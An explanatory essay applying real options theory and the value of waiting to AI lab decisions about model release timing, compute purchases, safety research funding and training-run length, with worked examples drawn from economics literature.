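# The option to wait in AI labs: releasing models, buying compute and funding safety research

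## Three timing decisions and the value of waiting

A real option is the right, without the obligation, to take a costly action later, after learning more. The name comes from finance, where a call option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price. Stewart Myers, a finance professor, coined "real option" in 1977 for similar rights outside the stock market, such as the right to build a factory. Taking the action is called exercising the option, and it uses the option up. Real options theory covers how to value such a right and when to exercise it.

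AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, hold many rights of this kind. A lab can release a finished model this month or keep testing it. It can order chips now or wait for the next generation. It can pay for safety research (work that makes AI models less likely to cause harm) today or wait until AI tools do part of that work more cheaply. Costs in AI fall quickly, which seems like a good reason to wait. It is harder to say whether this justifies putting off safety research. That depends on what the lab gives up by waiting and what it learns.

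### What each decision commits

By the time a model is ready for release, the lab has already paid to train it. That money is a sunk cost, which the lab cannot recover whatever release date it chooses, so it has no bearing on the date. Release is a new commitment that the lab cannot fully reverse. A lab that runs the model on its own servers can shut off access, but it cannot undo harm that users have already done. If it has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), it cannot get the copies back. When it decides, the lab does not know for certain how the model will behave in public use. Each month of delay loses the lab revenue and some of the model's lead over newer ones.

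The sunk part of a lab's spending on compute (the computing power it buys or rents) is the difference between the chips' price and their resale value. That difference is large even for new machines, as the MIT economist Robert Pindyck noted in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990). The lab is unsure how much compute it will need and how well next year's chips will perform for the same money. While it waits, it goes without the experiments and products that the chips would have run.

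Money spent on salaries and computing time for safety research cannot be recovered. Hiring is also partly irreversible, since Pindyck counts recruiting, training and firing among the costs an employer cannot get back. In other work, on building nuclear power plants, Pindyck distinguished two kinds of uncertainty that also apply here. Technical uncertainty is doubt about how much time and effort a project will take, and only working on the project resolves it. Input-cost uncertainty is doubt about the future price of labour and materials, which time resolves whether or not work has begun. A lab that puts off safety research until next year will learn what the research costs then, but not how hard the problem is. The main harm from delay is that models go into use without the findings that earlier work would have produced.

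### Why a positive net present value does not settle the date

The usual test for an investment is its net present value, which is expected gains minus expected costs, each discounted at the interest rate for the years until it arrives. Business schools teach students to invest if this value is positive. The rule works when the choice is now or never, but it fails when the same project will still be available next year. Investing today and investing tomorrow are then mutually exclusive, as McDonald and Siegel put it in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986) and the working paper behind it. An investor should therefore compare the net present value of investing now with that of investing later, and choose the higher.

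Suppose a lab's new model has a 0.8 chance of being safe. Releasing it earns 100 if it is safe and loses 300 if it is not. One more period of testing would show whether the model is safe, but would reduce the gain from 100 to 90.

- Release now: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20
- Wait, then release only if safe: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 72
- Option value of waiting: 72 − 20 = 52

Releasing now has a positive net present value, but waiting is worth more. The option value of waiting is how much more the decision is worth when the lab can delay it than when it must decide now or never. The calculation doesn't assume that the lab dislikes risk, since it compares only expected gains and losses. Waiting can also be better when the chance that the model is unsafe is below one in five. With the other figures unchanged, waiting is better whenever that chance exceeds about 3.2 percent, the point at which the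 expected loss avoided equals the expected gain given up.

Pindyck makes the same point with an example that involves no danger, only an uncertain price. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10 percent interest the factory is worth $1,100, so building now has a net present value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. Building today destroys the option to wait, so Pindyck adds that $386 to the cost of building, which brings the full cost to $1,186, more than the factory is worth. If the factory cost less than $642, however, the lost year of sales would outweigh the protection against a low price, and the firm should build immediately.

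### How far above cost the value must rise

A two-period model can show that waiting can be worthwhile, but not how long to wait when new information keeps arriving. McDonald and Siegel solved that problem for an option that never expires, and Avinash Dixit and Pindyck made the solution standard in their 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*.

The owner can pay a fixed sunk cost I at any moment and receive a project worth V. V follows geometric Brownian motion, meaning that it drifts and randomly fluctuates in proportion to its size. The interest rate is r, and the volatility σ is the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in V. The payout rate δ is the yearly income from the finished project as a share of its value, which the owner forgoes while holding the option. If δ were zero, the owner would lose nothing by waiting and would never invest.

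Write F(V) for the value of the option. While the owner waits, the option pays no income, so its expected growth must match the return that investors require. That condition gives an equation for F:

½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0

An option on a worthless project is worthless, which narrows the solutions to the form F = aV^β, with

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

Two conditions hold at the value V* where the owner should act. The option must be worth exactly what acting yields, so F(V*) = V* − I. The two curves must also meet with the same slope, so F′(V*) = 1; otherwise the owner could do better by acting at a slightly different value. Dividing one condition by the other removes a and leaves the rule:

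V* = β/(β − 1) × I

With interest and payout both at 4 percent and volatility at 20 percent, which are Pindyck's baseline figures, β comes to 2 and the threshold is twice the cost. A project that costs $1 billion should wait until it is worth $2 billion. The multiple moves a good deal with the inputs. At 4 percent interest the formula gives these thresholds:

| Yearly volatility | Payout 4% | Payout 8% | Payout 30% |
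|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.00 × cost | 1.39 × cost | 1.08 × cost |
| 30% | 2.76 × cost | 1.78 × cost | 1.17 × cost |
| 60% | 6.34 × cost | 3.61 × cost | 1.65 × cost |

The right-hand column is the relevant one for products that earn most of their money within a few years. Greater uncertainty still raises the threshold for acting, but waiting loses so much income each month that the old rule of acting when value exceeds cost is nearly right at ordinary volatilities.

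The working-paper version by McDonald and Siegel (1982) adds the case in which the opportunity may suddenly disappear, for instance because someone releases a better product. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that this happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. It enters the formula just as a higher interest rate would. In the baseline case, where V has no expected growth, a hazard rate of 20 percent a year lowers the threshold from 2 times cost to 1.33 times cost.

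There are two reasons for caution in applying the doubling rule to an AI lab. First, deriving the rule by option pricing assumes that investors can trade an asset that moves in step with V, and Pindyck allows that no such asset may exist for a new product unrelated to existing ones. The same mathematics then works with a discount rate that the analyst picks, but theory no longer determines the right rate. Second, the investment model assumes that V can fall towards zero but never below, so an investor can lose at most the outlay I. This assumption fits chip purchases fairly well, but not a model release that can lose 300 when its best outcome is worth 100.

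### Only bad news makes waiting worthwhile

The value of waiting comes from the chance of learning that a decision would be a mistake, so a lab gains less from finding out how good its model is than from finding out whether it should hold back. Bernanke (1983) made the general argument in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a paper on why business investment collapses and recovers so sharply over the economic cycle. The 1980 working paper gives the rule that a firm should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that news will soon reveal the investment as a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

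In the release example, the expected loss from delay is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the expected loss that waiting avoids is 0.2 × 300 = 60. The difference is the 52 found above, and it doesn't depend on the gain of 100. If the gain were 1,000 and the loss from delay were still 10, releasing now would be worth 740 and waiting would be worth 792, which is still a difference of 52. Information has value here only if it would stop the lab from releasing the model, because the lab would have released it anyway if the news were good.

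So the size of the net present value is a poor guide to timing. A lab should hold back the model worth 740 but immediately release a harmless model that is certain to earn 2 today and 1 next month. Bernanke made the same point more generally, noting that one can construct cases where a project with a small positive present value should go ahead while one with an arbitrarily large present value should wait.

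The upside does matter if it changes the cost of delay. Suppose the safe model earns 1,000 instead of 100, and waiting one period still loses a tenth of the earnings. Delay now costs 0.8 × 100 = 80, more than the 60 it saves, so the lab should release. Bernanke's result holds when the cost of waiting is fixed. Maoz, in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, confirms it for the continuous-time theory, where a change limited to very good outcomes can leave the investment threshold unchanged.

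Bernanke also observed that uncertainty affects the decision only if it is likely to shrink soon. He pictured an investor's beliefs as an urn of black and white marbles, to which each new observation adds one. The next marble is worth waiting for when the urn holds so few that one more would shift the proportions a lot, but not when it holds thousands. Even a serious doubt is therefore no reason for a lab to test for another month if the testing wouldn't reduce it.

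### Quasi-option value

Environmental economists had separately reached much the same idea some years earlier. A developer can't undo flooding or clearing a valley, but can still develop an untouched one later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis therefore undervalues leaving the valley alone. They identified an extra benefit of preservation, which arises because people will know more later. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value.

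Quasi-option value differs from the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's book, as Mensink and Requate showed in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2003). Fisher (1997) had claimed in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two were formally the same. Traeger (2013) states the difference most clearly in *What's the Option?*. Quasi-option value is what learning adds if the decision is postponed. Given that learning will happen, the Dixit-Pindyck value is how much more postponing is worth than the better of acting now and never acting.

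The release example shows the difference between the two. A lab that waits expects 72 if it learns and 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 12 if it learns nothing, with the possible loss still at 300. Quasi-option value is the difference, 60. Waiting without learning is 8 worse than releasing now, so the finance figure is 60 − 8 = 52.

Confusing quasi-option value with Dixit-Pindyck option value can lead to the wrong decision. In the earlier example, the model earns 1,000 if safe and loses a tenth of that gain by waiting. Waiting with learning is worth 720 and waiting without it is worth 660, so quasi-option value is still 60. But releasing now is worth 740, so the lab should release even though learning has value. The Dixit-Pindyck value is zero, which correctly indicates that the lab should not wait. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) concludes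 that quasi-option value, the environmental version, is of limited use in applied work, which seems right for choosing a release date. It is still the better measure of what a test is worth to a lab that has already decided to wait.

Few studies have measured how large such values are in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. By contrast, 158 people surveyed about water quality in an Iowa lake wanted compensation for giving up a year of learning that was more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement.

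The environmental model assumes that people learn by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that in Arrow and Fisher's 1974 paper, information comes with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Some facts about an AI model, however, can be learned only through use, so a lab that keeps the model to itself will not discover them. A limited trial is then the natural middle course between releasing the model and waiting. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a company choosing whether to deploy AI, run a pilot or wait, and finds that the pilot beats waiting exactly when the capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs.

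The other assumption is that only one of the two choices is irreversible. The OECD chapter gives climate policy as a case where both are, because neither the money spent on cutting emissions nor the climate that existed before the warming can be recovered. Safety research is similar. A lab cannot recover what it spends on research too early, and it may be unable to repair the damage if the research comes too late. Irreversibility alone therefore does not favour waiting.

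### When a delay is not an option

All the calculations so far assume that the lab makes the right decision at the end of the wait. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) examines whether organisations do. Adner and Levinthal argue that an option's value comes from the ability to abandon, and that spreading a payment over several stages does not create that ability. In what they call "wait and see", the holder of a share option watches a market price they cannot influence and decides on a known date whether to exercise. A company developing a technology is instead in "act and see", where its own work produces the new information and keeps suggesting new things to try.

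Projects there are hard to abandon because failure is almost impossible to prove. A missed milestone shows only that this team, with this budget, did not reach it in time. There is usually no expiry date that forces a decision. Executives who oversee many projects can drop one fairly easily, but the managers running it have careers tied to its survival, so they'll argue for another quarter. Staff at one technology firm used the name "death row" for projects that everyone had agreed to end but that kept getting extended.

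In the release example, waiting to test the model is worth 12 if the lab releases it whatever the result, compared with 20 for releasing at once. Let d be the probability that the tests catch a dangerous model and the lab then holds it back. Waiting is worth 12 + 60d, so it beats immediate release only if d exceeds about 13 percent. If the tests catch half of all dangerous models and management acts on half of those warnings, d is 25 percent and waiting is worth 27. Waiting is still better by 7, but it would be better by 52 if the lab caught and held back every dangerous model.

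A genuine option also limits what its holder can lose, normally to the price of acquiring and keeping it. Tewari condenses the tests into a credible right, a bounded downside and a meaningful later decision. Postponing a chip order passes easily, since the worst result is some months without the chips. Holding back a model passes only if the model does no serious damage in the meantime, through theft or the lab's own use. Postponing safety research may not pass, because if a dangerous system arrives first, the loss has no obvious limit and the later decision to fund the research may come too late to matter.

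*Real options as engines of choice and heterogeneity* (2004), a reply in the same issue of the journal, rejects conditions this strict. It requires only that there be future choices and some potential for exclusive access to the results, and argues that anything narrower is inconsistent with the theory. That may be a fair definition of where option value can exist, but it does not help a lab that formally has the choice and never uses it. Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix milestones, deadlines and grounds for stopping before the work begins, though they acknowledge that a team held to its original plan will sometimes abandon a discovery nobody had planned for. They also suggest that outsiders could identify firms that really manage their projects as options, because those firms should abandon more projects, and sooner, than other firms.

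## Waiting for a falling cost, and what technology adopters do

In the models so far, waiting is worthwhile because the investor might learn that a decision would be a mistake. A buyer with nothing to learn can also gain by waiting if the price is falling. A company that is certain it will want a machine, and certain what the machine will earn, may still do better by waiting two years to buy it. Bernanke's argument that only bad news makes waiting worthwhile does not apply to this company because it expects no news.

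### The rule for a falling price

Suppose that a technology costs C, that this cost falls at a steady rate g, and that adopting it yields a benefit b every year from then on. The interest rate is r, and the buyer cannot get the money back afterwards. If the cost today is C₀, adopting after T years is worth, in today's money,

e^(−rT) × (b/r − C₀e^(−gT))

The term b/r is the value of receiving b a year forever. At the best T, a slightly longer wait neither adds to the total nor reduces it. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the rule:

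b = (r + g)C

Here C is the cost on the day of adoption. During a short delay, the buyer goes without the benefit b but earns interest of rC on the purchase money and saves gC as the price drops. Waiting is worthwhile as long as rC + gC exceeds b. Under the net-present-value test, the buyer would adopt as soon as b exceeds rC. This test leaves out gC, which is much larger than rC when prices fall quickly.

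If a technology costs 100, yields a benefit of 20 a year and its cost falls at 50 percent a year, then at an interest rate of 5 percent, adopting it now is worth 20/0.05 − 100 = 300. But at first, delay saves the buyer 55 a year and forgoes only 20 in benefits. The buyer should wait until the cost reaches 20/0.55, or about 36, which takes about two years. Adopting then is worth about 329 in today's money. The difference of 29 is a fairly modest option value of waiting, and it exists even though nothing in the example is uncertain. A buyer who waits longer than about 5.4 years does worse than one who buys on the first day.

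A faster fall does not always mean a longer wait. With the other figures unchanged, the rule gives:

| Rate of fall (g) | Price drop in one year | Adopt when cost is | Best wait | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 100 | none | 300 |
| 25% | 22% | 67 | 1.6 years | 307 |
| 50% | 39% | 36 | 2.0 years | 329 |
| 100% | 63% | 19 | 1.7 years | 351 |
| 200% | 86% | 10 | 1.2 years | 368 |

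(The rate g compounds continuously, so it can exceed 100 percent, and the price drops by less than g over a full year.) When the price falls very fast, there is soon little left to save, while the buyer still loses 20 for every year of delay. Very rapid progress makes waiting more valuable but also means the wait should be short.

### Calculations that finish sooner if they start later

The same reasoning works when the cost is time instead of money. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, considered a researcher with a fixed budget who will buy one computer and run one long calculation on it. The paper, by a group at the University of Arizona's observatory, is partly a joke (a footnote mentions that it took two days to write), but the mathematics is sound. It assumes Moore's law in the form that the computing power available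 at a given price doubles every 18 months. If the calculation would take N months on today's machine and the researcher waits s months before buying, it finishes after this many months:

s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Waiting makes a job finish sooner only if N is greater than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. For longer jobs, the best wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months.

A 40-month job should therefore start after about 11 months. The job then takes 26 months on the newer machine, so it finishes at about month 37, nearly three months earlier than if it had started at once. (A remark in the paper gives the saving as five months, but that doesn't follow from the paper's equations.) The researcher could take two years off and still finish at about month 40. The gain grows with the size of the job. A job that would take ten years on today's machine should start after 40 months and would finish about five and a half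 years from now.

After the best wait, a job takes 26 months to run, whatever its size. Computing power grows by about 3.9 percent a month, so delaying a 26-month run by one month shortens it by one month, and the job finishes no sooner. This is the rule b = (r + g)C with the interest rate r set to zero, and it is also relevant to how long an AI training run should last.

The result depends on the researcher buying one machine and keeping it. Someone who rents computers and can move the calculation to a faster one when it becomes available loses nothing by starting today. The formula also measures only the finishing date, so it leaves out the value of partial results and of finding a bug in the program in the second month.

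### Technologies that arrive in generations

Most technologies get cheaper unevenly, as new versions appear at intervals that are hard to predict, and a buyer can purchase more than once. Economists have studied this form of the problem since at least 1976, when the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that people who expect a technology to keep improving will delay adopting it. Slow uptake of a clearly better machine therefore does not prove that buyers are ignorant or timid.

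Yves Balcer and Steven Lippman formally modeled the idea in 1984. In their model, a firm upgrades once its equipment has fallen far enough behind the best available. How far depends on how quickly the firm expects new discoveries. A firm may buy a machine it earlier passed over, even though the machine has not changed, because a long time without a new discovery gives the firm less reason to expect something better soon.

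Steven Grenadier and Allen Weiss (1997) added the choice of which generations of a technology to buy. A firm can buy every generation, skip the current one and buy the next, buy the current one and keep it, or wait until the next one comes out and buy the older one at a discount. Adopting early has a further benefit because, as Tewari notes, what a firm learns from the current technology can affect its later choices.

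In a 1998 model by Hossein Farzin, Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort, the available technology improves by jumps of random size at random times. A firm that can switch only once should wait until the technology reaches a certain level of efficiency. The firm can decide on that level in advance, but it cannot know when the technology will reach it. Under the deterministic rule above, the buyer knows both the threshold, a cost of 36, and the date the cost will reach it.

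All these models assume that buyers look ahead. *Innovation Subsidies versus Consumer Subsidies* (Torani, Rausser and Zilberman, 2014) states explicitly that a high rate of innovation in solar panels may delay adoption if consumers have rational expectations about prices. Buyers who do not foresee the fall in price would compare only b with rC and buy too early. A government programme that promises cheaper panels could therefore reduce sales at first, but only among people who believe the promise.

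### Do buyers and firms really wait?

The evidence is strongest for waiting under uncertainty. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, studied oil drilling in Texas. A company cannot recover the cost of a well after drilling it, but it can usually delay drilling. Kellogg inferred the expected volatility of oil prices from the prices of options on oil futures, and used a dynamic model to calculate how drilling should respond. Companies drilled less when expected volatility rose, by about as much as the theory prescribes. Kellogg also estimated that a firm that ignored changes in volatility would lose an economically significant amount. *Uncertainty and investment* (Dossani and Elder, 2024) used weekly counts of American oil rigs since 2012 and also found that uncertainty reduces drilling.

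These oil companies were waiting for information, and none of them could count on a falling price. Digital camcorders fit the rule b = (r + g)C more closely, since their prices fell and their quality improved quickly. Gowrisankaran and Rysman (2012), in *Dynamics of Consumer Demand for New Durable Goods*, fitted a model of forward-looking buyers to data on camcorder prices, sales and features. In their model, demand responded to a temporary industry-wide price change about 25 percent less over a year than over the first month, presumably because some people who bought during a price cut would otherwise have bought a few months later.

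That figure comes from a model that assumes buyers forecast prices sensibly, so it shows how much timing matters if they do, but doesn't independently prove that they do. The working-paper version, Gowrisankaran and Rysman (2007), gives some indirect support for the assumption, because its model with forward-looking buyers produced more plausible estimates than the usual models without them.

Households may put off buying solar panels both because the cost is falling and because future costs and savings are uncertain. Bauner and Crago (2015), in *Adoption of residential solar power under uncertainty*, asked why so few households bought panels despite generous subsidies. In Massachusetts in 2012, incentives cut the price of a typical small system from $22,952 to $13,587. They assumed that the savings from solar power and the cost of installing it both follow trends with random fluctuations.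 Households then buy when the present value of the savings reaches β/(β − 1) times the cost, as in McDonald and Siegel's model, but β depends on the trend in cost as well as on uncertainty. If there is no uncertainty and the yearly benefit b is constant while the cost C falls at rate g, households buy when b = (r + g)C, where r is the discount rate.

Bauner and Crago estimated the trends from electricity prices, installation costs and more than 3,000 household rebates. They found that a household should wait to buy until the discounted benefits reach 1.6 times the cost. In the earlier version, Bauner and Crago (2013), the figure was 1.8, and they calculated that households following this threshold would adopt 8 to 10 years later than households following the net-present-value test. That slower pace was closer to actual adoption, but the simulation did not test why households waited. Trouble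 borrowing money or not having looked into the subsidies could produce similarly low uptake. The 1.6 figure also doesn't separate waiting for cheaper panels from waiting to see what electricity prices do.

The evidence on AI itself is newer and mixed. Tewari cites *Awaiting the Prompt?* (2026), in which Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues found that firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after an AI assistant was publicly launched in late 2022. They interpret the cut as firms using their option to wait while they were unsure what the technology would do.

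Uncertainty did rise at such firms. *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of American corporate bonds from 2021 to 2024, compared firms before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, share options implied more volatility at the exposed firms, analysts disagreed more about their prospects, and lenders charged them more, by nearly 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. This fits the waiting explanation, but higher borrowing costs also give a firm a reason to invest less even if it sees no value in waiting.

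*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) reports a result that seems to point the other way. It measures AI exposure with betas from September 2025, which are statistical estimates of how sensitive a firm is to AI. Firms with higher AI betas went on to increase capital spending faster, even after adjusting for industry and other characteristics, but their research spending did not grow significantly faster. Both findings may be right. The earlier one concerns exposed workforces just after a surprise in 2022, while this one concerns spending three years later, when some firms may have stopped waiting. A high AI beta may also identify the companies that build AI infrastructure, which would be spending heavily anyway.

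### Deploy, pilot or wait

Besides investing or waiting, a firm that is unsure about AI can run a pilot, which in Tewari's model costs less than full deployment and teaches the firm how to use AI, but earns nothing immediately. There are two dates. The quality of the best available AI is m₀ now and M at the second date, with an expected value of μ. Using AI yields the firm's own capability k₀ multiplied by the quality of the AI. Full deployment has a sunk cost I, and the discount factor v converts later gains into today's money. The three choices are worth:

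- Deploy now: k₀m₀ − I + v(k₀ + d)[m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)]
- Wait: v × the expected value of max(k₀M − I, 0)
- Pilot: −p + v × the expected value of max((k₀ + ℓ)M − I, 0)

A pilot costs p and raises capability by ℓ, while full deployment raises it by d. The term ρ is the share of later AI progress that an early deployment can incorporate without a second investment. It is high for a company that can easily swap in a new model and low for one that has built its procedures around the quirks of a single model.

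A firm that waited or ran a pilot can decline to deploy if future AI turns out disappointing, so more uncertainty about M raises the value of waiting and piloting but doesn't change the value of deploying now. The effect of faster expected progress depends on ρ, because better future models benefit an early adopter only in proportion to ρ but fully benefit a firm that held back, provided it eventually adopts. Progress that makes AI more valuable can therefore also make committing today less attractive, which Tewari calls the AI waiting paradox.

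Tewari's worked values show the effect. Deployment costs 2, a pilot costs 0.12 and today's AI has a quality of 1.

| Expected future quality | Share of progress captured (ρ) | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

For a firm that captures 20 percent of progress, raising expected future quality from 1.8 to 2.4 turns immediate deployment from a small loss into a small gain, so it would now pass an ordinary net-present-value test. But the pilot's advantage over immediate deployment also grows, from about 0.2 to 0.7, and the share of progress a firm must capture to justify immediate deployment rises from about 48 percent to 73 percent.

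The pilot does well here partly because the example assumes that it adds 0.4 to a capability of 0.8, twice what full deployment adds, for 6 percent of the price. If it added only 0.2, as deployment does, the formulas would give −0.045 for the pilot at an expected quality of 1.8, and the firm should wait. At an expected quality of 2.4, the pilot, at about 0.33, would still be the best choice for a firm with a low ρ. So the case for "pilot early, commit late" is strongest when progress is fast, and at slower rates it depends on how much the firm learns from a pilot. Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI companies, presents the numbers as illustrations, not estimates. The model also leaves out rivals, except as a fixed cost that the firm subtracts from the value of waiting or piloting.

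### What the rule takes for granted

The rule b = (r + g)C assumes that the price will fall whether or not the buyer acts. That is reasonable for one household considering solar panels. But Bauner and Crago point out that installation costs depend partly on installers' expertise and the scale of their work. These savings come from learning by doing, so if every household waited for cheaper installation, much of the fall would not happen. A buyer who makes up a large part of the market, or who must do the work that brings the cost down, cannot treat g as independent of their own decision. In the example with a cost of 100, waiting two years for a fall that never comes is worth about 271 in today's money, compared with 300 for adopting at once.

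The rule also assumes that a late adopter loses only the benefits of the years spent waiting. Suppose instead that the whole opportunity might vanish during the wait, and that adopting would secure it. At the start of the example, waiting saves a net 35 a year but puts 300 at risk. Immediate adoption is then best if the hazard rate is above about 12 percent a year, and even a rate of 5 percent cuts the best wait from two years to about ten months. If the price fell at 200 percent a year instead of 50, the threshold for immediate adoption would rise to about 62 percent. The tolerable risk is much smaller if being late could cause a loss greater than the opportunity itself, as it might in safety research. With 3,000 at stake and the price again falling at 50 percent a year, a hazard rate of about 1.2 percent a year would be enough to rule out waiting.

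## When to buy compute and start a training run

Training a large model means running one long calculation on thousands of chips. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a lab that starts later gets more from each dollar but has less time to train before the model is due. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has used this trade-off to estimate how long a training run should last.

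### The best length for a training run

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. The developer buys chips at time S and trains on them until the deadline T. Price-performance, the amount of computation per second that a dollar's worth of chips can do, grows at a steady yearly rate g. By the deadline, each dollar has bought this much computation:

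H₀e^(gS) × (T − S)

Here H₀ is the price-performance at time zero. A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

T − S = 1/g

So the best run lasts 1/g years, whatever the budget. At that length, waiting one more day improves the chips by the same proportion as it shortens the run. Gottbrath and colleagues' 26-month result follows the same logic, except that they fixed the amount of work instead of the finishing date.

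Algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same performance with less computation, enters the formula in the same way. If a developer has to settle on its methods before the run begins, g is the sum of the hardware and algorithmic rates. The formula then gives the run that maximizes effective compute (computation adjusted for the quality of the methods) per dollar.

A run slightly shorter or longer than the best length yields close to the maximum. The formula gives 82 percent of the maximum for a run half as long as the best one, and 74 percent for a run twice as long.

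### From 3.6 years to about nine months

In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues worked through several scenarios, which differ in what improves while the developer waits.

| What improves with waiting | Combined yearly rate | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

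The table includes budgets because spending on training was growing much faster than chips were improving, so a developer who waited could expect to have more money. That reason for waiting disappears if the developer can add chips during a run, because money that arrives later can still be spent on that run. In that case, counting only better chips and growing budgets, the best run length goes back to 3.6 years. In May 2026 Epoch added a case in which the developer can add chips during the run but cannot change the algorithms. At the 2022 rates, the best length in that case is 10.2 months.

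The least certain input was the rate of algorithmic progress. It came from a 44-fold efficiency gain over seven years in computer vision, and Sevilla and colleagues suspected that some kinds of progress had been faster.

In a 2025 update, Epoch AI estimated that algorithmic progress is threefold a year and that chip price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year. The formula uses the natural logarithms of these figures, 1.10 and 0.30. They add up to 1.40, and 12/1.40 is 8.6 months, the figure Epoch published, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch left out growing budgets, reasoning that developers can now add chips during a run with some engineering effort.

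Most of the 1.40 comes from algorithms, so the best length for a training run depends on a quantity that people measure in very different ways. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated algorithmic gains of about sixfold a year. That would cut the best length to between 5.7 and 5.8 months, depending on the hardware rate used.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the rate is much lower. It estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer (the design behind today's language models), have probably produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. It attributes much of the rest to better training data, to tuning for particular hardware, which has a limit, and to counting some hardware gains twice. At 30 percent a year, the best run would last about 21 months. That is probably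 too long, because a developer who starts later also benefits from better data.

The same essay includes a check that doesn't require sorting gains into categories. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a program called nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. That roughly 600-fold fall is a combined rate of 0.91 per year, which implies a best length of about 13 months for a training run. However, GPT-2 was tiny by current standards, and costs at the frontier may fall at a different rate. Taken together, these estimates seem to put the best length between six months and a little over a year.

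### How long runs actually last

Real runs have been shorter than the 8.6-month limit but are getting longer. Epoch's update covers 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute at release. Their training time grew by about 1.4 times a year. On that trend, runs would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. That date is roughly consistent with large runs such as the one for Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, which took up to 90 days. At the same growth rate, a 90-day run would lengthen to 8.6 months in a little over three years.

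If training runs stop getting longer, training compute may grow more slowly, because longer runs have accounted for about a third of its growth since 2018. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

The evidence that developers reason this way is weak. A 2023 test of the model on 95 past training runs found none longer than six months, which is consistent with the limits in the table. But the average run used a type of chip that had been on the market for about two and a half years, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. If developers were giving up training time to get newer hardware, those with better chips should also have had shorter runs, but they did not.

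One reason is that new chips arrive every year or two, so a developer who postpones a three-month run by a few weeks will usually end up with the same chips. The model also counts the full price of the chips against a single run. By its formula, a three-month run gets only about two-thirds of the effective compute per dollar that an 8.6-month run would. But the lab will use the chips afterwards for the next model or to serve customers, so a short run wastes less than the formula implies. The more easily a lab can move chips between uses, the less it loses by keeping a run short. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool".

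The model fits even less well when developers rent their chips. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer who rents should wait as long as possible and then train for a short time on a very large number of chips. But a training run can be split across only so many chips, and a cloud provider may not have enough available. In practice, developers seem mostly to weigh what further training would add against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing later.

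So 1/g is better used as an upper limit on the length of a training run than as a target. Uncertainty probably lowers that limit, as Sevilla and colleagues also suggest, because a lab partway through a year-long run is less free to adopt a method discovered in month four.

### Why scarcity can reverse the case for waiting

The length of a run and the date for buying chips are separate decisions, especially when the same chips will serve many runs. Under the rule from the previous section, a lab should wait to buy as long as the yearly benefit b is less than (r + g)C. If price-performance improves at a rate of g = 0.30 and interest is r = 5 percent, the lab should wait if a chip would bring in less per year than 35 percent of its price plus an allowance for wear. In a competitive market, yearly rent covers about the same costs (interest, the fall in the chip's value and wear), so the rule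 amounts to buying when the chip would earn more than its rent.

Buying compute now probably makes sense for a lab with more customers than it can serve. Anthropic took in about $1.70 for each dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). That is an average over all its compute, including research that earns nothing yet, and an additional rented chip may earn less.

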